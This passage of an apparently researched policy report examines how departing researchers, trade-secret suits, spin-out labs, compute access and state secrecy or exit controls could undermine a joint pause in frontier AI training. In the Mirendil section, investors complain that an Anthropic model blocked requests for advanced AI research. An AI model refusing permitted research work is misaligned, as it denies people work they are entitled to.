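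Apple alleges that OpenAI told candidates to bring Apple prototypes to job interviews and questioned them about unreleased products. One candidate allegedly replied that they "didn't even know we could take those from the office", according to Fox Business' *Apple accuses OpenAI of telling recruits to bring Apple prototypes to interviews*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that Apple also accuses the defendants of teaching new recruits how to avoid scrutiny as they left.

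OpenAI denies all this. Its *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) says the company neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. OpenAI has accused Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft and asked the court to dismiss the suit.

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to forbid former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending.

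By then, OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues (Mendes (2026), *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). It also agreed to forensic copying of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Later that month, the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' devices and tools (AppleInsider (2026), *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*).

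Apple has already got further than xAI did, but the injunction it wants would not remove any of the more than 400 former Apple employees who work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California. He thought OpenAI would be in trouble if those employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

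### Using a suit to protect a pause

A paused lab would have very little time. Apple's October hearing came 96 days after it sued. Suppose, as before, that researchers leave one month into a six-month pause and that their new employer needs four months to build a stronger model. If their old lab sued on the day they left, a similar hearing would come early in the fifth month of the pause, just before the rival finished. If the lab spent two months investigating first, the hearing would come after the pause ended.

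A temporary order like the one against Li can come much sooner, but a lab needs strong evidence to get one, usually copied files. Later remedies do little to protect a pause, because if a court awards damages after a rival has trained a dangerous model, the model will still exist. Apple argued similarly about its devices when it asked for an injunction in August, saying that each day of delay let OpenAI build more of the stolen information into its products and made the harm harder to undo (9to5Mac).

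The lab that owns the secrets must also want to sue. If three labs paused together and a fourth hired researchers from one of them, the other two could not sue, because the secrets were not theirs. Federal prosecutors can bring charges, as they did against Levandowski, but only for stealing secrets. Ignoring a pause does not violate trade-secret law.

A lab may decide not to sue because it fears putting off future recruits or giving its opponent's lawyers access to its records. It may also hold back because it has hired people who brought secrets with them. Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI accused a former employee who had returned to Apple of sending more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence to support the claims.

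Even a lab that sues can settle on terms that do nothing for the pause. Uber promised not to use Waymo's information, but another company might instead pay for a licence, which would let it continue training.

### Does the threat of a suit deter rivals?

Lawsuits might still protect a pause by making rivals more careful about whom they hire. OpenAI dropped Li once a court intervened, and Uber fired Levandowski. Biermann (2026) reported in *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene, hardware product* that the Apple case was putting companies' recruitment and onboarding under unprecedented scrutiny. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans* of the risks of hiring from an established competitor without strict controls. Under the DTSA, a court can also triple the damages for wilful misappropriation.

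This is a good reason to expect fewer stolen files but a much weaker reason to expect fewer departures, because a hiring company can reduce its legal risk without turning anyone away. It can tell candidates not to discuss confidential work, have them certify that they have brought no documents, and keep records of how it developed each new method. A researcher hired this way still brings their judgement and much of what they remember.

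Losing a trade-secret lawsuit may also cost too little to deter a leading lab. Uber's settlement was about as large as the pay packages Meta reportedly offered individual researchers in 2025. A company that expected a few months' lead to be worth billions might accept that risk, especially since it would probably not have to pay until long after the pause ended.

Still, a lawsuit can hurt the defendant before a court rules on it. OpenAI was preparing to go public when Apple sued, and the case has left investors uncertain about its plans for new devices. A rival in that position might turn down a researcher it suspected of copying files, even if it thought it could win in court, but it would have much less reason to reject one who had taken nothing.

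## New labs founded by departing researchers

Researchers who start their own company don't need a rival to hire them, but they have to find their own money, chips and colleagues, and rebuild software that their old lab spent years writing. Their progress is a fair test of how much their knowledge is worth without that lab's resources.

Few spin-out labs have reached the frontier. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates when six young labs will have a frontier model, meaning one in the top five on a recognized index or, if the lab releases nothing, one that reporters and independent experts consider equally good. The last column of the table gives the median forecasts for five of the six labs, though the ranges around them are very wide. For Anthropic and xAI, the column gives the date each first had a top-five model on Chatbot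 Arena, where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers.

| Lab and launch | Who left | Reason they gave | Money raised | Compute | First model | Top-five model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and others, from OpenAI | Scaling needs safety work alongside it | $704 million by April 2022 | Rented, later from its investors Google and Amazon | Claude, trained in spring 2022 | May 2023 |
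| xAI, 2023 | Eleven people, mostly from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft | To understand the universe | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | Its own data centre, with 100,000 chips in 2024 | Grok, November 2023 | August 2024 |
| Reflection AI, March 2024 | Misha Laskin, from DeepMind | To build open-weight models | About $4.6 billion | Rented from SpaceX by the month | Beam 1.0, October 2026 | Forecast: October 2031 |
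| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy, from OpenAI | To work free of commercial pressure | About $8 billion | Google's chips, then Nvidia's | None | Forecast: April 2031 |
| Thinking Machines, February 2025 | Mira Murati and about 20 others, from OpenAI | To make AI easier to understand and customize | More than $2 billion | A gigawatt of Nvidia systems, starting in 2027 | Inkling, 2026 | Forecast: January 2032 |
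| Ineffable Intelligence, late 2025 | David Silver, from DeepMind | To build AI that learns from experience | $1.1 billion | Nvidia chips on Google Cloud | None | Forecast: October 2036 |
| Recursive Superintelligence, May 2026 | Former research leaders from DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and others | To automate AI research, then other science | $650 million | $410 million contract with Amazon | None | No forecast |
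| Mirendil, June 2026 | Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, from Anthropic | To give outsiders automated AI research | $200 million | Not disclosed | None by June 2026 | No forecast |
| Discovery Loop, August 2026 | Jeff Dean and others, from Google | To automate research | First round still open in August | Google Cloud | None | Forecast: January 2038 |

### How Anthropic began

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. It wished them well and said their next project would probably involve less product development and more research. Early in 2021 they founded Anthropic. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, an overview by the investment firm Radical Ventures, counts seven founders: Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others. The others included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and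 Sam McCandlish, who had helped show that language models improve predictably with more data and compute.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that while building GPT-2 and GPT-3, his group had come to believe that models would keep getting better with more compute, but that scaling them up would not be enough to make them safe. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its decision to sell its models, since he had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. The founders therefore resembled Klepper and Thompson's managers, who leave after losing an argument about strategy, except that the founders wanted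 more caution.

Much of what Anthropic's founders took with them was already public. OpenAI had published the scaling results in January 2020 and a detailed paper on GPT-3 that May. But they could act on those papers quickly because they had done the research. By December 2021 Anthropic had trained models with up to 52 billion parameters, a little under a third of GPT-3's size. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, around the time that Meta, with far more money, released its copy of GPT-3.

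Anthropic then held Claude back for about a year. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, it explained that it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than release it, partly because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude that same month, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and said that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So a spin-out lab founded by unusually cautious people held a model back, much as Google had done with LaMDA, and released it after a competitor had released its own. Like Google, it kept training new models in the meantime.

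Anthropic's early funding came partly from people worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led one of $580 million in April 2022. Google and Amazon invested later and supplied much of its compute. In March 2024 Claude 3 Opus replaced OpenAI's GPT-4 at the top of Chatbot Arena. Axios reported that by November 2025 Anthropic expected to end the year with annualized revenue of $9 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $15 billion. FutureSearch calls Anthropic the top lab of 2026.

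### Another competitor, or a better example?

People disagree about whether Anthropic has made AI development safer. Its founders took frontier skills out of OpenAI and created another leading competitor, which put pressure on other labs to move faster. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, writing that a company that is ahead speeds up the field. Researchers have also left Anthropic to found new labs, including Mirendil.

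Amodei argues that the world is still safer than it would have been without Anthropic. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes and match its practices to compete for staff. He thinks the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads. This gives the company a safety argument for trying to lead, which its investors already want.

Safety frameworks are probably the best evidence for his view. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked leading labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar without Anthropic's example. Anthropic also loosened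 its policy in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to halt development.

Another frontier lab makes a joint pause harder to arrange, because one more company has to agree. If three labs each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing (an invented number), all three would agree about 51% of the time (0.8³). Adding a fourth lab with the same independent chance would reduce this to about 41%. But if the fourth lab were certain to join, the chance would stay at 51%, and it would rise if that lab made the other three more likely to agree.

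Anthropic's effect on a joint pause depends on how reliably it would join one and how much it influences other labs. It delayed its next model in November 2026, which suggests it is more willing than most to slow down. But it dropped its earlier pledge because it did not want to pause alone, so it might not stay in a pause that a rival had left.

### xAI's faster climb

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 researchers and engineers. Most came from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the company began with recent knowledge from several leading labs. It released its first chatbot, Grok, that November. Grok 2 ranked in the top five on Chatbot Arena in August 2024, about 17 months after xAI's incorporation, and Grok 3 took first place in February 2025.

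xAI could not have progressed so fast on its founders' knowledge alone. It raised about $12 billion in 2024 and built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days. CNBC reported that Musk had also asked Nvidia to redirect thousands of chips meant for Tesla to two of his other companies, xAI and X. Very few departing researchers could raise money or obtain chips on this scale.

xAI has had trouble staying at the frontier. Half of its 12 founders, counting Musk, had left by February 2026, and FutureSearch now groups it with Google and Meta as companies that can't keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If xAI struggles with its own data centres and billions of dollars, a spin-out lab with rented chips will probably find it harder still. But for a pause, a lab that gets to the frontier briefly might be enough to cause the harm.

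### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* traces the split to Sutskever's wish to make OpenAI's models as safe as possible and avoid developing them dangerously fast. The founders promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and said this would shield them from short-term commercial pressure. But they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible, as long as safety stayed ahead.

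Reports differ on how much SSI has raised. The Next Web reported $6 billion in June 2026, and Globes reported $7 billion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* finds three rounds totaling $8 billion: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) announced the last investment without disclosing its size. The deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's newest systems, which will increase its compute about tenfold. Google Cloud had announced an agreement in April 2025 for SSI to use Google's own AI chips, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence Inc*.

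By October 2026, 28 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product or paper. The investor Gavin Baker had predicted a launch in August, but none followed. FutureSearch estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything before the end of the year, and a 42% chance that it would publish nothing through 2028.

SSI may have made progress without showing it, since it always planned to work in private. Sutskever said in July that it had research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia saw some of that research before investing, which is mild evidence that it is promising, though Nvidia also profits when a lab wants more of its chips. If SSI built a frontier model, outsiders might learn of it only through leaks. That would complicate any joint pause SSI had not joined, because the other labs could not easily tell how far along SSI was.

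SSI is also a poor test of whether researchers can use their old employer's methods at a new lab. It has about 50 employees, and FutureSearch could identify only two as former senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The company says it is following a new research direction, so it depends more on Sutskever's judgement than on a training recipe he remembers from 2024.

### Thinking Machines

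In September 2024, Mira Murati said she was leaving OpenAI to make time for her own exploration. When she announced Thinking Machines the following February, her team had about as much recent experience of frontier training as a new lab could have. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that the company raised about $2 billion in July 2025, Silicon Valley's largest first funding round at the time.

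Its first product, released that October, was Tinker, a tool for adapting open models that other companies had trained. Its own first model, Inkling, came out in 2026 with 975 billion parameters. At release, it ranked thirteenth of about 100 models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The team could train a very large model, but even with former OpenAI staff and $2 billion, it could not match the leaders in its first year and a half or so. FutureSearch thinks the company could become a good business without ever reaching the frontier.

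Meanwhile, Thinking Machines was losing its most knowledgeable people. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Lilian Weng left that summer. One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mostly about money, and suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to hurt Thinking Machines' fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave.

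If OpenAI did intend that, it found a way to slow a spin-out lab without a lawsuit or noncompete. A paused lab could try the same. But it would have to offer high pay for work other than frontier training, and Kahn and Goldman think Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz may have wanted to do more applied research and build products.

### Labs that plan to automate AI research

Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil are more worrying for a pause near the self-improvement threshold, because both want to build AI that does AI research.

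Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, launched publicly in May 2026, months after its founders set it up. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 employees. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and another co-founder, Tim Rocktäschel, is a professor at University College London who used to work at Google DeepMind. Rocktäschel argues that knowledge is growing too fast for people to absorb, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Recursive wants to solve this by automating the scientific method, starting with AI research.

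Recursive had results within months. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's system set records on three benchmarks and beat a result that people had spent two years improving. One of the benchmarks, NanoGPT Speedrun, is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight chips. So a small company can already automate useful AI research without owning a frontier model. But the contest is tiny by frontier standards, and methods that speed up small models often help less with large ones.

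Socher said that Recursive's advantage would compound as its system ran by itself. The system will also need more and more compute, because each experiment suggests others. Jason Bennett, who manages Amazon's work with start-ups, called this a compounding demand for compute. He was announcing a contract to supply it, but Pachocki and Anthropic have also said that progress depends heavily on compute. If they are right, a spin-out lab will still need a large data centre even with automation.

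Mirendil more closely matches the feared case, in which someone who built a lab's research automation leaves and rebuilds it elsewhere. Its founders, Neyshabur and Mehta, met in 2019 at Google, where Neyshabur later helped lead reasoning research for Gemini. Both then moved to Anthropic and left soon after it released Claude Opus 4.5.

In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026), two partners at Andreessen Horowitz, explain why the investment firm co-led Mirendil's first funding round. They write that most of the big labs have built a research platform for their own use but have little reason to sell it to competitors. Mirendil plans to train models that are expert in AI research and build a product around them, first for engineers and AI researchers and later for scientists who cannot program a model themselves. Such a product could be worse for a pause than one more frontier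 lab, because every customer outside the pause could use it.

Mirendil's founders know how the platform worked, but they left Anthropic without Claude and need another model to run it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing services. Bornstein and Aubakirova also complain that Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked requests for advanced AI research.

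Open-weight models could fill that gap. Bornstein and Aubakirova cite Cursor, a coding company that began with other companies' models, then built its own on top of open ones, and now trains frontier models from scratch at SpaceX. They note that the best open models currently come from China. A spin-out lab could also start from an open model and postpone its first expensive training run. It would start no further behind the frontier than the best open model.

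FutureSearch thinks investors in new labs cannot believe in recursive self-improvement. If they did, they would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to automate research first and pull further ahead. This is a reasonable criticism of those who fund labs that won't reach the frontier until the 2030s, but Mirendil's investors are betting on self-improvement directly and don't expect the leading labs to share it.

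### New labs that are trying something else

Many of the other new labs are pursuing different approaches from their founders' earlier work. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that human-level AI will come from language models, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion to pursue a different design. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build AI that learns from experience instead of human data. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and DeepMind, raised $300 million to automate scientific experiments (Bort, 2025, *Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers raise whopping $300M seed to automate science*).

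TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) suggests that the big labs' commercial goals leave their researchers less room for new ideas, and that people who have worked at the frontier can see what those labs are neglecting. Founders who pursue these neglected ideas take their judgement with them but have less use for their old lab's recipes. They are also less of a threat to a pause unless their new approach works, in which case it could advance AI by a route the paused labs were not watching.

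FutureSearch expects Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop to build a system for automated research that runs mainly on other companies' models. If those companies paused, Discovery Loop would have to use the models they had already released or train its own.

### What a frontier model costs

Training a frontier model cost far less when Anthropic began than it does now. An outside estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, so Anthropic's first $124 million would have paid for about 25 such runs. By November 2025 a frontier run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Axios expected the price to approach $1 billion soon. At that price, all the money Recursive has raised would not pay for one run. Anthropic's success is therefore a poor guide to what seven people leaving a lab could do now.

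Estimates of the cost of training the largest models vary with what they include. Bornstein and Aubakirova write that it takes tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of chips. That presumably covers data centres, which a lab can use for many runs, and the smaller experiments that come before a big run. A spin-out lab can rent chips instead of buying them, and its founders may remember which experiments to skip, but it still has to do the final run.

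Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new labs that have raised about $40 billion in total over three years. Those pursuing general intelligence have raised about $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the established frontier labs. Radical expects most of the new labs never to reach the frontier, but thinks one success could pay for a whole portfolio. Investors who think this way would keep funding spin-out labs during a pause even if they expected nearly all of them to fail.

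A pause could also improve the newcomers' chances. FutureSearch's dates assume that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep improving their models, so a new lab has to catch up with competitors that are still advancing. Beam 1.0 scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index when Reflection AI released it in October 2026, while the fifth-best model scored 54. Inkling would score about 25 on the same scale. During a joint pause, the fifth-best score might stay at 54, and newcomers could reach it well before the 2030s.

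### Waiting for chips

A new lab with the money may still be unable to buy enough computing power. Radical Ventures thinks that the main constraint is now guaranteed multi-year access to compute, and that compute takes up well over half of a typical new lab's spending. Recursive's contract with Amazon is worth 63% of the funding it announced in May.

Nvidia gives priority to its largest chip buyers, according to Kahn and Goldman. Thinking Machines has a better agreement than most new labs, for at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. But Nvidia plans to start deploying them only in early 2027, about two years after Murati announced the company, and a gigawatt is about a tenth of what OpenAI is planning for Stargate, its data centre project. New labs do have the advantage of few customers, so they can use nearly all their chips for research.

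Labs that can't wait to build their own data centres have to rent space in someone else's. Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for space in a data centre owned by SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. At that rate, the $4.6 billion Reflection has raised would last about two and a half years if it spent money on nothing else. Either company can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could cut off Reflection's main source of compute.

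Many of the new labs depend on incumbents in this way. Google Cloud supplies compute to Ineffable and Discovery Loop as well as SSI, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, supplies Recursive. A joint pause that included the cloud companies could therefore cut off much of the compute that spin-out labs need. But the same companies profit from the newcomers. Google's venture arm helped lead Recursive's funding round, and Google was Discovery Loop's founding investor. If Google stopped its own frontier training, it would still own part of labs that kept training.

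Nvidia has even less reason to help. According to Radical Ventures, it invests in new labs more often than any venture capital firm, and a pause by its biggest customers would leave it with more chips to sell to everyone else. Researchers who left a paused lab to start their own could then get chips sooner.

### Keeping the team together

Thinking Machines has lost staff for several reasons that also apply to other new labs. Kahn and Goldman explain that established companies can pay far more in cash, and that Google and Meta let some researchers turn shares into cash within months. A start-up's shares might eventually be worth billions or nothing. Axios reports that researchers also want compute, influence and the freedom to choose their own approach. A small lab may be able to offer only the last two.

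SSI lost Daniel Gross, then its chief executive, to Meta in June 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried and failed to buy the company. SSI had perhaps 20 employees that spring, so the loss of anyone senior would be hard to absorb. A large lab can replace a researcher who leaves, but at a spin-out that researcher may have been the only person who knew how to do something.

These losses may be smaller during a joint pause. Capabilities researchers at a spin-out lab would have less reason to return to companies that had stopped frontier training, so the pause might do more than the new lab's pay to keep its team together. If only one lab paused, its rivals would still be hiring from both the paused lab and the spin-out.

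### The labs that nobody hears about

The labs in the table are all well known, either because they succeeded or because famous people founded them. *The OpenAI mafia* (Rollet and Davis, 2026) lists 18 start-ups by former OpenAI employees, from rivals like Anthropic to companies that have attracted investors without showing much yet. Such lists leave out groups that never raised money and those that closed before anyone wrote about them. If 100 groups left the big labs, ten became well known and one of those reached the frontier, counting only the well-known groups would give a success rate of 10%, when the true rate was 1%.

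Radical Ventures calls Anthropic and OpenAI "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier. These two examples show that it is possible, but not that it is likely. Radical also has a financial interest in this view, since it has invested in several new labs and invites founders to get in touch.

Even well-funded labs often end up inside a larger company. Inflection AI, whose founders included two former DeepMind researchers, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and built a model close to GPT-4 in performance. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff. Amazon hired the founders of Adept three months later, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI that August. In each case, researchers took their knowledge back to a large company, though not always the one they had left.

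These examples are also biased in the other direction. Most of these labs are less than three years old, and some are not trying to build a frontier language model, so counting them all as failures would be wrong. None of them began because a lab had stopped frontier training. Founders who left for that reason might be more dangerous than Silver or LeCun, because they would want to finish a model they already knew how to build.

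## What states can do to hold their scientists: clearances, secrecy and exit bans

A California lab that pauses has few legal ways to keep its researchers away from rivals, but a government has many more. It can imprison people who reveal certain information or help certain foreign projects, and some governments also bar scientists from leaving the country. Most of these powers were developed in response to nuclear weapons and espionage. The United States has used few of them on AI researchers, but China now reportedly requires some leading AI staff to get permission before going abroad.

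### Clearances and lifelong secrecy

A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information. Before seeing any, an American signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement whose duties apply during access "and at all times thereafter" unless the government releases the signer. Under the Espionage Act, revealing defence secrets can bring ten years in prison, and passing them to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or death.

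The government may also have to prove much less than a company does. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without showing it to the agency first, though he had promised to. The government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take everything he had earned from the book. xAI, by contrast, lost its suit against OpenAI because it could not show what OpenAI had done with xAI's secrets.

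A security clearance does not tie anyone to an employer. Engineers with clearances often move between defence contractors, and the clearance makes them easier to hire. If the government classified a paused lab's methods, the lab's researchers could still join a rival, but they could discuss the methods only with people who had both a clearance and a need to know. A spin-out lab would need official approval to work on the classified methods.

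The government would first need the right to classify those methods. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order behind most American classification, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. A training method that Anthropic developed with its own money would not normally qualify. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials impose secrecy orders on private inventions, and more than 5,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. But that power applies to patent applications, so a lab can avoid it by not filing one.

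### Restricted data

Nuclear secrets follow a different rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it. On a literal reading, the definition covers a bomb design that a physicist works out alone at home.

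Trade-secret law allows a spin-out lab to rebuild a paused lab's method without copying anything, but an equivalent of restricted data for AI could cover that lab too. The penalties are also much heavier than under trade-secret law, up to life in prison for someone who reveals restricted data to help a foreign country. The government can ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

In 1979, the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March, but in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows the government to suppress secrets that private citizens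 work out for themselves.

AI would also be harder to define for secrecy rules than a bomb. The same training method can produce a coding assistant or a system that automates AI research, so a definition broad enough to cover the important methods would also make much of computer science secret.

Secrecy helped keep American physicists from founding private bomb companies, and so did government ownership of all the special nuclear material in the country, which lasted until 1964. A physicist who quit a weapons lab had no material for a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which private companies own and rent to spin-out labs.

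### Limits on working for foreigners

Several American laws restrict work for foreign employers, even when it reveals no secrets. Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act bars anyone from helping to produce special nuclear material abroad without permission from the Department of Energy. The department's regulation, 10 CFR Part 810, covers technical help as well as blueprints, but exempts public information and basic research.

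Allen Ho, a naturalized American engineer, recruited experts in the United States, without authorization, to help a Chinese state company with nuclear reactor technology. He pleaded guilty, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. Prosecutors did not need to show that anyone had stolen a file, so the law he broke could cover tacit knowledge, which trade-secret law probably cannot protect.

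A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3073a, bars people who held certain intelligence posts from doing security-related work for any foreign government, or for a company it controls or largely finances, for 30 months after they leave. The ban is permanent for a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. The government can grant waivers, and violators can face up to five years in prison. Congress tightened the law in 2022, after former American spies had carried out hacking operations for the United Arab Emirates.

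A similar ban on moves between AI labs would outlast most pauses. In the earlier example, it would delay the existing rival's stronger model from month 5 of the pause to month 35.

The closest precedent in the technology industry is a rule that the US Commerce Department published on 7 October 2022. It requires "US persons" to get a licence before supporting chip development or production at Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as anyone in the United States. Support includes shipping parts or servicing machines, even if no American technology is involved. Wilfully violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

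This part of the rule took effect after five days. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of Chinese chip companies. The Commerce Department later explained that the rule did not cover clerical work, and in 2023 it exempted most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

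The rule depends on legal status, which people can change. In 2025, the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC disclosed that its founder, Gerald Yin, had given up his American citizenship and become a Chinese citizen again. A researcher with enough to gain could do the same.

None of these laws stops an American researcher from leaving one American lab for another. A government that wanted to prevent such moves would probably need something like Britain's Essential Work Order of 1941. It required workers in listed industries to get an official's permission before quitting, and employers to get permission before dismissing anyone. Britain introduced the order in wartime, and an American version for AI researchers would face strong opposition in peacetime.

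### Passports

Americans generally cannot legally leave the country without a valid passport, so refusing someone a passport can amount to an exit ban. The courts have limited the government's power to do this, but less than its critics hoped.

In the 1950s, the State Department denied the artist Rockwell Kent a passport after he refused to sign a statement about whether he had been a Communist. The Supreme Court ruled for him 5–4 in Kent v. Dulles (1958). It held that the right to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress had not authorized the department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations.

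But the Supreme Court upheld a passport revocation in Haig v. Agee (1981), by seven votes to two. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and agents abroad. The State Department revoked his passport under a regulation covering people whose activities overseas were likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. Agee was revealing secrets, whereas Kent had only refused to discuss his beliefs.

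If a researcher from a paused lab planned to work in London, their case would be much closer to Kent's than to Agee's. Knowing something valuable is not an activity that damages national security, and most of what the researcher knew would not be classified. The government would have a better case if the researcher had promised trained models or secret methods to a hostile military.

Revoking a passport also does little about someone who has already left. Agee was living in West Germany when he lost his, and he later received passports from Grenada and Nicaragua. Edward Snowden, who had leaked surveillance secrets, was stranded in Moscow on his way from Hong Kong after the United States revoked his passport. Russia eventually made him a citizen.

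The government has a more direct power over foreigners. Under an immigration regulation, 8 CFR 215.3, officials can stop a foreigner from leaving if they believe the person has defence secrets and is likely to reveal them. Many researchers at American AI labs are not citizens. If the government treated AI methods as defence secrets, it could hold some of these researchers more easily than their American colleagues. This would also give foreign researchers a strong reason not to come.

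### Soviet scientists who could not leave

The Soviet Union required citizens to get exit visas and routinely refused them to people who had worked with secrets. Many of those it refused were Jewish scientists and engineers who wanted to move to Israel, and who became known as refuseniks.

Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied to leave the Soviet Union in 1970 and did not get out until 1987. Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), waited from 1971 to 1988. Any technical secrets they knew must have been largely out of date by then. Applicants often could not find out which secret was the problem or when it would expire, so officials could also use secrecy to punish them.

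Many refuseniks lost their jobs when they applied to emigrate. The state kept them from helping other countries but also lost their work, which hurts a country trying to stay ahead. This might suit a pause better, since the aim is to stop certain research.

The policy also led to trade penalties. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal US trade terms to Communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia now has a milder version of the Soviet system. Under a 1996 law, it can stop people who have had access to the most sensitive secrets from travelling abroad for up to five years after their last access, and a commission can extend this to ten.

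The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave a country. It allows limits only when they are provided by law and necessary for purposes such as national security. In 1999, the UN committee that interprets the treaty said that holding state secrets is not by itself enough reason to keep someone in a country. The United States has ratified the treaty, but China has only signed it.

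### China's travel limits on AI staff

China has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, some prominent academics and managers of state companies. It has extended similar controls to private AI companies in stages. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some staff at DeepSeek had been required to hand in their passports.

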